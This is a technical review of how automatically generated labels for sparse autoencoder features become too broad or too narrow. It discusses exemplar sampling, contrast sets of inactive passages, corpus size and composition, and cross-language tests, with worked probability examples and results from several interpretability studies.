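Paulo and colleagues' main text attributes overly broad labels to stratified sampling, but the appendix describes the food sample as random. The distinction probably matters little because the two kinds of sample are so similar. A more important gap is that the paper gives no count of how often each outcome occurs. Judging by the medians, the wider sample seems to help more than it hurts on fuzzing and detection, but two chosen examples can't show how common empty labels are.

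### How much depends on the draw

Each of these labels also comes from a single draw of example passages, and another draw under the same rule might have produced a different label. To measure the effect on scores, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the whole process with new draws of active passages for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score from draw to draw, and close to 0 if the scores depend mostly on the draw.

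| What changed | Consistency of detection scores, Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| The draw of active passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The explainer model | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Individual features' scores changed far more when the example passages changed than when the explainer model or the wording of the label did. The average score over all features barely changed, because gains for some features offset losses for others. But the ten highest-scoring features with one sample of passages were no more likely than chance to be among the top ten with another.

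Much of this variation may come from the passages used for testing rather than from differences in the labels' breadth, since the labels remained similar across draws when van der Ben and colleagues compared them by meaning. But that comparison is a weak check on breadth, because it might also rate "financial terms" and "central-bank decisions on interest rates" as similar. The experiment also used only 320,000 tokens of text per corpus, against Paulo and colleagues' ten million, which probably made its scores noisier. With 200 test passages per feature, the gap of 0.19 between the two detection scores for the "buffer" feature is much too large to be due to chance in testing. It is harder to guess whether the explainer model would have made a similar mistake with a second random sample of food passages.

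### Random passages, output effects and layers

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found that the passages that activated a feature most strongly were often so alike that the explainer model copied their shared surface pattern. They were studying Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. To find out what the experts do, they trained dictionaries of about a million features on three layers and had GPT-5.5 label a sample of the features.

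To fix this, they showed the explainer model the five strongest passages plus five chosen at random from the remaining active passages. In the prompt, they present the two groups separately and explain that the random group is there to prevent overfitting to the most extreme cases. This gives the explainer model a reason not to assume that only a narrow label could explain why the strongest passages are similar. Paulo and colleagues' prompt leaves this information out.

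GPT-5.5 also received information that doesn't come from passages, including the feature's effect on the model's output. Zhuo and colleagues multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, then listed the ten tokens the feature promotes most and the ten it suppresses most. These lists can lead to a specific label when the passages can't. For example, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation. The text before such words varies a great deal, so a label based on passages alone is likely to be vague, but a list of promoted tokens shows the pattern. Zhuo and colleagues give such features labels that begin with "Say", as in "Say however".

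Output effects are generally a poor substitute for example passages. Puri and colleagues tested labels based only on the tokens each feature promotes. They had a model write text to fit each label and measured how reliably that text activated the feature more than ordinary text did, a score they call clarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, these labels averaged 0.38, compared with 0.57 for labels based on the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

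The other addition was the position of the feature's layer. According to the prompt, early layers tend to have features for particular words and formatting, middle layers for more abstract properties, and late layers for what the model is about to output. The prompt instructs the explainer model to use this only as a tiebreaker, because a wrong guess about the kind of feature could otherwise override good evidence from the passages.

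The instructions encourage both general and specific labels. GPT-5.5 had to look for a single thread that explains every activation and to "Reject hypotheses contradicted by any example". Taken literally, this would let one stray passage rule out a good narrow label. If 5% of a feature's active passages were strays, five random exemplars would include at least one 23% of the time. Other instructions push towards specific labels. For example, GPT-5.5 had to choose "European capitals" over "locations" and avoid phrases such as "xxx-related" and "xxx words". But a label can avoid those phrases and still be broad. The prompt gives "medical terminology" as an example of a good label, so "financial terms" would presumably pass.

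If there is no consistent pattern, GPT-5.5 may answer "Uninterpretable". For the food feature, that answer would have been more honest than a sentence about prepositions, but it would still have missed the pattern.

Some of the resulting labels are very specific, such as "Binary search loop condition" for a feature active only at the "less than or equal to" sign in a binary search. Zhuo and colleagues also found that 86.7% of the labels for features driven mainly by one expert concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of labels sampled from the other experts. This is good evidence that the labels usually get the subject right, but it doesn't show how broad they are, because "Java code" would have counted just as well as a precise label. Zhuo and colleagues did not compare labels with and without the random passages, output effects or layer information, so the contribution of each is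 unknown.

### Number, length and activation strengths

Using more exemplars usually raises scores a little. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the gains stopped at about 40. Puri and colleagues tested 5, 15 and 50 exemplars, using only the passages with the strongest activations. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, clarity rose from 0.56 to 0.57 and then 0.60. Purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only on text that fits the label, rose from 0.67 to 0.69 and then 0.71. Clarity for ordinary neurons rose slightly more, from 0.63 to 0.69.

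The number of exemplars affects a label's breadth differently under top and random sampling. With top sampling, adding exemplars brings in passages that activate the feature less strongly. Forty passages make up the strongest 10% for a feature active on 400, but the strongest 80% for a feature active on 50, so the same setting can produce narrow labels for common features and wider ones for rare features. With random sampling, adding exemplars brings in more passages that don't fit the best label. If 5% of the active passages don't fit, ten exemplars include at least one of these 40% of the time, and 40 exemplars do so 87% of the time. Van der Ben and colleagues caution that the higher scores from larger samples may reflect more general labels rather than more accurate ones. Puri and colleagues' labels rose in both clarity and purity, which counts against this explanation in their case, since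 labels that only became more general should have lost some clarity.

Passage length limits how specific a label can be. If the name of the central bank lies outside a 32-token passage about a quarter-point rise in interest rates, the explainer model can't include it in the label. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the length had no significant effect on scores, but they expect their method to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. They left such features for later work because longer passages would mean either showing fewer of them or paying for a more capable explainer model. The lack of an average effect probably means that most of the features they tested depend on nearby words, or that the extra detail doesn't raise scores on their tests.

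Activation strengths could help with a mixed sample, because the explainer model can give less weight to weak passages. The measured gains are small. In Paulo and colleagues' test, scores on fuzzing and detection rose by only 0.01. Puri and colleagues compared showing activation strengths as numbers with putting simple markers around the activating words. For SAE features, numbers raised clarity from 0.57 to 0.59 and purity from 0.69 to 0.72. For neurons, purity also rose by 0.03, but clarity stayed at 0.67. The passages in this comparison were all among the strongest, so the explainer model had little opportunity to use the numbers to tell strong activations from weak ones. Neither group tested whether activation strengths prevent empty labels like the one for the food feature.

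### What a sampling rule can and cannot fix

Changing the sampling rule can correct a label that is too narrow because the explainer model was not shown the feature's weaker activations. It can also make a pattern easier to see, as the strongest passages did for the food feature, but no single rule does both for every feature.

One solution would be to write a label from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores better. For the two published pairs, this would select the wide "buffer" label and the food label. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, writing a second label for each of a million features would cost $200, but detection scoring with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $5,900 for each set of a million labels.

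Changing how active passages are sampled does much less to correct a label that is too broad, because every active passage fits "financial terms". Choosing between two labels by their scores would not reliably correct it either. The feature is inactive on 380 financial passages, but a random sample of 100 inactive passages would include only about four of them, so "financial terms" would lose very few points.

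## How passages that do not activate the feature narrow the label

Suppose a feature does not activate on a passage about mortgages. This is evidence against the label "financial terms" but not against "central-bank decisions on interest rates". A contrast set is meant to supply such evidence. It is a group of inactive passages that the explainer model reads alongside the exemplars. Paulo and colleagues' standard prompt does not include one.

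*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a prompt, written for models trained on scientific papers, that applies this idea in two steps. The explainer model first lists the topics, concepts and methods that the strongest passages have in common, then crosses out everything that also occurs in passages with zero activation. This removes "financial terms" only if at least one of the inactive passages is financial, and it can't produce a good label that the explainer model didn't list in the first step.

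### Random passages and similar passages

Suppose a researcher draws ten inactive passages at random. The invented corpus has 9,980 inactive passages, of which 380 are financial, so the chance of drawing at least one financial passage is:

1 − (9,600 ÷ 9,980)¹⁰ ≈ 32%

In 68% of cases, all ten random passages given to the explainer model are about sport, cooking or other unrelated subjects, and the label "financial terms" separates them perfectly from the exemplars. A 95% chance of including at least one passage about finance would require nearly 80 random passages.

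The same difficulty arises with single words. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive passages are extremely varied. A feature that responds to a word only in one context looks just like a feature that responds to the word everywhere, because the random passages are unlikely to contain the word.

If the researcher instead picks the ten inactive passages most similar to the exemplars, nearly all of them will be financial. These hard negatives immediately rule out "financial terms" as the label. But a search for similar passages also finds exceptions even when they are rare. For example, "financial terms" would be the right label for a second, hypothetical feature that is active on 380 of the 400 financial passages. The table gives the chance that ten inactive passages include at least one financial passage.

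| How the researcher picks ten inactive passages | Narrow feature (active on 20 financial passages) | Wide feature (active on 380) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32% | 2% |
| By similarity to the exemplars | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A financial passage in the random set is about 16 times as likely with the narrow feature as with the wide one, so it is good evidence that "financial terms" is too broad. A financial passage in the similar set is almost no evidence, because the search would have found one for either feature. A varied sample of exemplars could still show whether the label is too broad, but an explainer model that sees only the strongest passages might narrow a label that was already correct. One precaution would be to show some inactive passages from each set and explain in the prompt which set each came from, much as Zhuo and colleagues did with their strongest and random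 exemplars.

### Where similar passages come from

*Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for EleutherAI's feature-labelling library Delphi, describes how the library can search for hard negatives by meaning. A small language model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. FAISS, a tool for searching large collections of such lists, then finds the inactive passages closest to the active ones. When a user selects this option, Delphi switches to its ContrastiveExplainer, which puts both kinds of passage in one prompt. The example settings allow up to 15 exemplars but only five inactive passages. Five is enough if the search works, but five random passages would include a financial one only 18% of the time.

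Searching for inactive passages that are close in meaning to the exemplars makes the label more specific about subject matter. If an exemplar reports a central bank's rate decision, the closest inactive passages are probably about mortgages, bond yields or inflation, and the label has to exclude them. The method is much less useful for a feature that depends on particular words, such as one that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Its exemplars could be about anything, from traffic to parenting. The search would return more passages about traffic and parenting, few of which would contain "stop" at all, so they would not rule out the overly broad label "the word *stop*".

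A second method uses the SAE itself, in which features with similar directions often have related meanings. EleutherAI took passages that activate a feature's nearest neighbours, measured by cosine similarity. These passages should be difficult because of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. EleutherAI used the passages to test labels, but they could also be given to an explainer model.

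Including passages that activate neighbouring features in the contrast set forces the label to distinguish a feature from similar ones. The 101 features that share the label "plural nouns" in McCann's collection would need such passages. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish highly similar features. The method cannot supply a distinction if the dictionary has no neighbouring feature for it. For example, if no nearby feature is active on mortgages, no mortgage passage enters the contrast set, and the label "interest rates" remains although it is too broad.

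A feature's neighbours also tend to be active on the passages that activate it. A researcher who collects a neighbour's passages without checking whether they activate the original feature will present some active passages as inactive. EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that its method did not thoroughly account for this, and moved the results to an appendix.

The third method is to edit an exemplar. EleutherAI proposed two kinds of edit as future work, again for testing labels. One replaces the activating word with a synonym on which the feature is inactive. The other keeps the word and has a language model rewrite the relevant context around it. The researcher then runs each edited passage through the model under study to see whether the feature is still active.

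An edited copy shows which part of a passage matters, because everything else stays the same. The strongest passages for the "buffer" feature from Paulo and colleagues led to a label about things that separate or protect. If the feature became inactive when "barrier" replaced "buffer", the label would have to mention the word and not just the concept. Edits can also correct a label that is too narrow, which the other two methods cannot do. If the feature in the invented example stayed active when "Bank of England" replaced "Federal Reserve", the label "Federal Reserve rate rises" would be wrong. However, an edit tests only what somebody thought to change, and a clumsy edit can produce text so odd that the feature's response means little.

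Some newer systems let the explainer search for contrasting passages that do not activate the feature. *Automating interpretability with agents*, for example, gives an agent a tool for this search.

### Close negatives, components and trees

Ma and colleagues also object that the explanations they call "overly broad" do not account for polysemanticity, the tendency of a single feature to respond to several unrelated things.

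They propose three changes. The first is to search for inactive sentences that are similar enough to the active ones to falsify a bad label. The second is a structured format in which a label consists of separate components. A feature active on rate decisions and bond auctions could then have a component for each instead of the single label "financial terms". The third is an explainer that refines its explanations iteratively in a tree-based procedure.

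Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer improved explanations, and that the similar sentences exposed biases in existing interpretation methods. The paper therefore supports using close negatives to find faults in labels, and using the new format and the tree to write better ones. It is weaker evidence that simply showing close negatives to an ordinary explainer model would narrow its labels.

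### A controlled test with images

To measure how inactive passages affect a label, a researcher has to change what the explainer model reads while keeping the test the same. Delphi's option for hard negatives changes how each feature's record of passages is assembled, and the scorer model takes its inactive passages from that same record. Turning the option on therefore probably changes the test too, so a lower score could mean either a worse label or a harder test. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* has a similar problem because it combined inactive documents with a new label format. None of these text-based projects isolates the effect of showing inactive passages to the explainer.

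In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) labelled SAE features from vision models on three sets of images: computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck cancer tissue, and satellite images. The explainer was GPT-4.1, and they repeated the experiment on faces with Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model. The explainer saw either active images alone or active images with negatives from one of four sources. In every case, GPT-4.1 graded the label on up to 100 active and 100 inactive images that the explainer had not seen. The explainer's instructions differed slightly because an explainer without negatives cannot compare two groups, but the grading was identical.

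The table gives the average F1 as a percentage. Guessing would give about 50.

| Negatives shown to the explainer | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3 | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest real image, by features | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest real image, by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
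| Generated counterfactual | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random negatives helped on faces and satellite images. On tissue, the gain of 0.6 points was smaller than the 0.9 that Meissen and colleagues consider detectable. Qwen3 gained the most by far, 14 points, which took it from barely above chance to slightly above GPT-4.1. A weaker explainer may depend more on negatives because it is worse at identifying what positive examples have in common.

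The generated counterfactuals are the visual equivalent of edited passages. Meissen and colleagues start from an image's embedding *z* and shift it along the feature's direction *v* until the activation changes from its present value *a* to a chosen target *a*\*:

*z*\* = *z* + (*a*\* − *a*) *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖²

Dividing by the squared length of *v* makes the activation exactly equal to the target. An image generator then turns the new embedding back into a picture. Doing this twice, with a high target and a low one, produces a pair of pictures that should differ only in the feature.

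Counterfactuals worked for faces, where many features correspond to something that can be added or removed, such as glasses or a hat. With GPT-4.1, they beat random negatives by 1.3 points, but Qwen3 did better with random negatives. On tissue and satellite images, counterfactuals did worse than no negatives. Features in those datasets often concern the whole image, and Meissen and colleagues ask what the counterfactual of "open water" would be. The generator would have to replace the entire scene, so the two pictures would differ in many ways. The positive pictures were also generated, so part of the loss may come from poor positives rather than from the contrast.

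Edited passages would presumably also work better for features that respond to a particular word than for features that respond to a topic. Replacing the word is a clean test of the first kind, but removing a topic such as central banks from an article about it means writing a different article.

The poor results for the nearest real images are a bigger problem for the case for hard negatives. With GPT-4.1, these images led to worse labels than no negatives on all three datasets, and even with Qwen3 they did much worse than random images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images differing only in the relevant property are rare. The nearest match to an image of a smiling man in glasses may also have a different background, and the explainer may name the background.

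Their search method may also have contributed. They aimed for images near the top of the inactive range. If the positives came from the top tenth of active images, for example, the target was the 95th percentile of the inactive ones. Their search formula also covers the whole dataset, including active images. Some of the "negatives" may therefore have shown the property that the explainer had to name, even though the prompt described them as images without it. Delphi's search avoids the second problem because it considers only inactive passages. It also measures similarity with a separate text model, so the result for images might not carry over.

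Two aspects of the study limit what it can establish about breadth. First, its estimates of detectable differences account for the choice of test images but not for the draw of images shown to the explainer. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments with text, the draw of examples shown to the explainer was the largest source of variation in individual features' scores. Second, its measures of precision and recall do not seem to separate labels that are too broad from labels that are too narrow, as the ordinary measures would. One failed label, "Old Wooden Interior Background", had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43, but the ordinary formula would give an F1 of 0.64. The three numbers are consistent if each is the average of a score for the active images and a score for the inactive ones. A label that accepted 9 of 100 active images and no inactive ones would then have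 these scores, but so would a label that accepted all 100 active images and 91 of 100 inactive ones. Random negatives clearly improved the labels for faces, but the scores can't show whether they did so by making the labels narrower.

### Naming the wrong difference

A contrast set is useful only if the feature is the main difference between the two groups. With only a few passages, other differences arise by chance. Suppose all the exemplars about rate decisions contain a number, as do 30% of inactive passages. Five random inactive passages will all lack numbers 17% of the time, and "sentences containing numbers" will then separate the groups as well as any other label. With 20 random passages, the chance falls below 0.1%.

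Meissen and colleagues trained detectors for 14 facial attributes whose correct names they already knew, then had an explainer label each detector with the help of random negatives. For "dark hair", the explainer wrote "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", probably because the negatives included people in hats or headscarves. Most of the other labels were close to the truth, and the 14 labels averaged an F1 of 85.2, compared with 88.2 for the correct names.

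Scores may fail to reveal such an error if the accidental property usually accompanies the real one. Meissen and colleagues derive a simple approximation. Let φ be the F1 that the correct label would achieve, and let *c* be the share of images with the correct property that also fit the wrong label, on the assumption that the share is the same in the other direction. If the detector's mistakes are independent of the overlap between the labels, the wrong label has an F1 of about:

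*c* × φ

With φ at 0.95 and *c* at 0.8, the wrong label would score 0.76. A correct label for a less reliable feature could easily score the same.

Contrasting two sets of text to select features can also mislead researchers before any labelling begins. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined supposed reasoning features selected this way. Some of these features may track accidental wording cues in the reasoning text. To expose this, the team had a language model write counterexamples. Counterexamples would also work for a label like "sentences containing numbers", since a single sentence that contains a number but does not activate the feature refutes the label.

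### Negatives that belong with the positives

Similar passages make chance differences less likely, because they share more with the exemplars. The risk is that some of them may fit the label. In the invented example, three of the passages that fit "central-bank decisions on interest rates" are inactive, perhaps because their activations fell just short of the threshold. A random set of ten inactive passages would include one of these three only 0.3% of the time, but a search for the ten most similar would probably find all three.

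The explainer model then has to account for three passages about central-bank decisions that apparently do not activate the feature. The procedure in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* would have it reject the central-bank label because the topic occurs in the inactive passages. It would be safer to instruct the model to prefer labels that exclude most of the inactive passages than to have it reject any label that fits even one. Researchers could also leave out inactive passages with activations close to the threshold, but this would remove some of the most informative passages along with the misleading ones.

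When the eight exemplars come from top sampling, the label "Federal Reserve rate rises" fits all eight and none of the three similar negatives, while the central-bank label fits all eight exemplars and all three negatives. Because of these negatives, an explainer model would reasonably choose the first label, which is too narrow. A random sample of ten exemplars would prevent this.

Some of the labels for facial attributes are too narrow in this way. The explainer labeled "mouth open" as "Wide open mouth (shouting/screaming expression)" and "headphones" as "Wearing a headset with microphone". The negatives are not necessarily the cause, since the active images also came from the upper part of the range, where mouths are probably open widest.

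## How the text corpus limits what a label can say

Researchers normally take both the exemplars and the contrast set from one corpus, the text they run through the model under study. If the corpus lacks a kind of passage, no sampling rule or search for hard negatives can supply it.

Suppose the corpus in the invented example mentioned no central bank except the Federal Reserve. Every passage that activates the central-bank feature would then be about the Federal Reserve, and an explainer model could reasonably label the feature "Federal Reserve decisions on interest rates". That label would be too narrow, because the feature also activates on other central banks' decisions. Now suppose a second feature activates only on the Federal Reserve's decisions. The label "central-bank decisions on interest rates" would be too broad for it, but the corpus has no passage about another central bank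 that would show this. The two features activate on exactly the same passages in this corpus, so an explainer model can't tell them apart, and whichever label it writes will be wrong for one of them.

### The arithmetic of rare features

Even a varied corpus may contain too little text about a rare subject. Paulo and colleagues used a corpus of ten million tokens, in which a feature that is active on one token in a million will be active on about ten. That is too few to supply the 40 exemplars their explainer model normally reads.

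These ten tokens are also unlikely to come from ten different documents, because a document about a rare subject tends to mention it repeatedly. If the feature is active on five tokens in each relevant document, the corpus will contain about two such documents, perhaps two reports on the same Federal Reserve meeting. If such documents are scattered at random, however, a corpus of this size will contain none of them 14% of the time and only one 27% of the time.

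Ten exemplars from two documents are weaker evidence for a narrow label than ten independent exemplars. In the invented example, 22 passages fit the central-bank label and eight fit "Federal Reserve rate rises". Under the size principle, ten independent exemplars that fit both labels favour the narrower one by (22 ÷ 8)¹⁰, or about 25,000 to one. If the ten come from two documents and each document counts as one observation, the ratio falls to (22 ÷ 8)², or about eight to one. An explainer model that reads the ten passages without their sources could easily become far too confident in the narrow label.

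Some projects use much less text than Paulo and colleagues. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses about 500,000 tokens to write labels and the same number, from different articles, to test them. The table gives the expected number of active tokens for two features, one active on one token in 50,000 and the other on one in a million.

| Text | 1 token in 50,000 | 1 token in a million |
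|---|---|---|
| 320,000 tokens (van der Ben and colleagues, per corpus) | 6 | 0.3 |
| 500,000 tokens (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for labels) | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 million tokens (Paulo and colleagues) | 200 | 10 |
| 100 million tokens | 2,000 | 100 |

In a corpus of 500,000 tokens, a feature has to be active about once every 17,000 tokens to fill a set of 30 exemplars. Rarer features either get a label based on a few passages or drop out of the study. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten active passages per feature, they lost 51% of their features for Apertus 8B.

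### How many features a corpus reaches

Paulo and colleagues counted how often features were active in ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text. They also tried the Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets that is closer to the SAEs' training text. The counts are averages over the model's layers for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 9B, one with about 131,000 features and one with about 16,000.

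| Features in dictionary | Text | Context length in tokens | Active fewer than 200 times | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | About 10% | – |

On RedPajama-v2, nearly 20,000 features in the larger dictionary were never active, so they could not be labeled. Another 15% of the dictionary's features were active fewer than 200 times. Their labels can look as authoritative as any other, even though the evidence may come from very few documents.

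Switching to the Pile made most of the silent features active, which suggests that the mix of text matters as well as the amount. But about 14% of the features, almost the same share as before, were still active only between one and 199 times, which is thin evidence for a label.

The smaller dictionary had far fewer features that were rarely active. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to particular datasets, which would be expected if larger dictionaries contain rarer features.

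Context length is the number of tokens that the model processes at once. When documents are cut into stretches of 256 tokens, the model can't use text from before each stretch, so a feature that depends on that text may stay inactive. The share of features that were never active fell from 15% with 256-token stretches to 5% with 1,024-token stretches, the length used to train the SAEs. Short stretches could also make a label too narrow. For example, if a feature is active on both a company's name and later references to the company, short stretches might contain only the name.

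### The same neuron on four datasets

Researchers knew that labels could depend on the corpus before they began using SAEs to find features. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran the model on about 625,000 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most.

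One neuron, number 221, seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset. The Quora sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have written a specific and convincing label that was useless for the other two.

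Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often common words occurred at different levels of activation. Within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets.

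Combining the datasets would not have solved the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten strongest sentences in one dataset with its ten strongest in another, the two ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, every sentence in one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence in the other, so the top ten from the combined text would all have come from one dataset. To include both, a researcher would have had to draw exemplars from each dataset separately.

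These results may overstate the problem for SAE features. Random directions in BERT produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so some of the neurons may have had no single meaning to find. Neuron 221 might also be responding to several unrelated things, which would make the neuron itself part of the problem. But someone with only Quora questions can't discover either possibility.

### Why similar scores don't mean similar labels

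Paulo and colleagues found little difference between scores on the two corpora. For the larger dictionary, the median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile. On the test of similarity in meaning, the medians were 0.67 and 0.69. They concluded that features active on RedPajama-v2 were generally as interpretable as those active on the Pile.

The result is reassuring about average scores but is weak evidence about the breadth of labels. A feature must be active to receive a score, so the many features that were inactive on RedPajama-v2 could not lower the median score on that corpus. The scores also depend on the test passages, which seem to have come from the same corpus as the exemplars. In a corpus that mentions no central bank except the Federal Reserve, the label "Federal Reserve decisions on interest rates" would score perfectly for the central-bank feature.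 In a more varied corpus, the much broader label "central-bank decisions on interest rates" would also score perfectly. A label that is too broad could do well on both corpora, because random inactive passages rarely include near misses.

Individual features' scores can also change a lot between corpora even when the medians are equal. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled and scored the same features on each of four corpora: the Pile, Wikipedia, computer code from GitHub, and C4, a collection of web pages. For Pythia 160M, the average detection score varied only from 0.66 to 0.69. But individual features' scores were less consistent across the corpora, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus.

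Some of this inconsistency is appropriate, since a feature for a programming construct should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor consistency even between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar kinds of general web text. Random variation in which passages were chosen probably explains much of the inconsistency, because new samples from a single corpus also gave very inconsistent scores. The experiment therefore shows that a stable average isn't evidence of stable labels, but it can't show how much changing the corpus altered the labels' breadth.

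In the earlier experiment, Paulo and colleagues evaluated a single SAE and changed the text on which they recorded its activations. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the choice of *training* text matters little. The two experiments are therefore more alike than this description suggests, and in both, average scores were insensitive to the corpus.

### One language in two alphabets

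A label like "political leaders" doesn't mention a language, so a reader would expect the feature to be active on political leaders in any language the model understands. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests this expectation with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A sentence can be converted mechanically from one alphabet to the other without changing its words or meaning.

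Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each sentence was paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each sentence.

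The features did seem to represent meaning to some extent. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have different words, grammar and script, but 39% of the features active on either sentence were active on both, averaged over sentences and layers, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and Karne kept only those that described content rather than grammar or language. If such a label is accurate, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the feature was inactive on those versions, for four of the model's 62 layers.

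| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, a feature was nearly five times as likely to be inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence as on an English paraphrase. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on every version of a sentence about a leader, Hu, advising developing countries, except the Serbian Cyrillic one. A label like this is too broad, and adding "mainly in English and Russian" would make it more accurate.

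The comparison between languages probably exaggerates the gap. Karne chose the features because they were active on English and Russian, which favors those languages, and describes the absolute differences as upper bounds. Karne also recorded only the last token, so a feature counted as inactive may have been active earlier in the sentence. Neither problem easily explains the gap between the two Serbian versions, which have the same word order and were not used to select the features. That gap was negligible at layer 16 but reached a factor of 1.35 at layer 53 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The Cyrillic version uses more tokens per word, but differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how many features the two versions shared.

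Features respond unevenly across languages, but their labels omit this. Different wording from the explainer model would not have changed much. Karne found almost the same gap between scripts whether the labels came from Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite, and including labels about grammar or language barely changed the results.

Karne suggests that the features are less reliable on forms of text that were rare in the model's training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages, Russian of 6% to 7%, and Serbian of 0.2% to 0.27%, with an estimated 30% of Serbian text in Cyrillic. The order of these shares fits the results, although the experiment did not vary the training data.

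The same imbalance makes these failures hard for an explainer model to detect. Even if a feature were equally active in every language, 40 random exemplars from the web would include at least one in Serbian only about 10% of the time. Serbian passages would be just as scarce among random inactive passages. Karne proposes drawing exemplars from several languages but does not test whether this improves labels.

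A corpus can also understate how widely a feature responds. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that SAEs trained only on text produced features in Claude 3 Sonnet that also responded to images. One feature was active both on general discussion of security vulnerabilities and on code that contained them. A corpus of prose alone would show only the response to discussion. The paper calls these observations very preliminary, but they show that a label can be too narrow even when it fits every active passage in a very large text corpus.

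### How much text, and what kind

A rough calculation shows how much evidence a narrow label needs. Suppose an explainer model proposes "Federal Reserve decisions on interest rates", but 10% of the documents that activate the feature are about other central banks. The chance that *n* independent documents include none about other central banks is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29 documents. If only 5% are about other central banks, it takes 59 documents to get below the same threshold.

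If a feature is active on five tokens in each document where it appears, and on one token in 50,000 overall, it appears in one document for every 250,000 tokens. Ten million tokens would contain about 40 such documents, enough to expose the 10% exception. For a feature active on one token in a million, 29 documents would require about 145 million tokens. These figures assume the corpus contains the exceptions in proportion to the feature's real activity. If the corpus contains no text about other central banks, adding more of the same text won't reveal the exception.

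A narrow label also needs evidence from near misses, which here are passages about other central banks' decisions. If the feature is inactive on 29 independent near misses, it is probably active on fewer than 10% of such passages. About 30 documents on each side of the label's boundary would therefore be a reasonable minimum, although a label can have several boundaries, such as the institution, the type of decision and the language.

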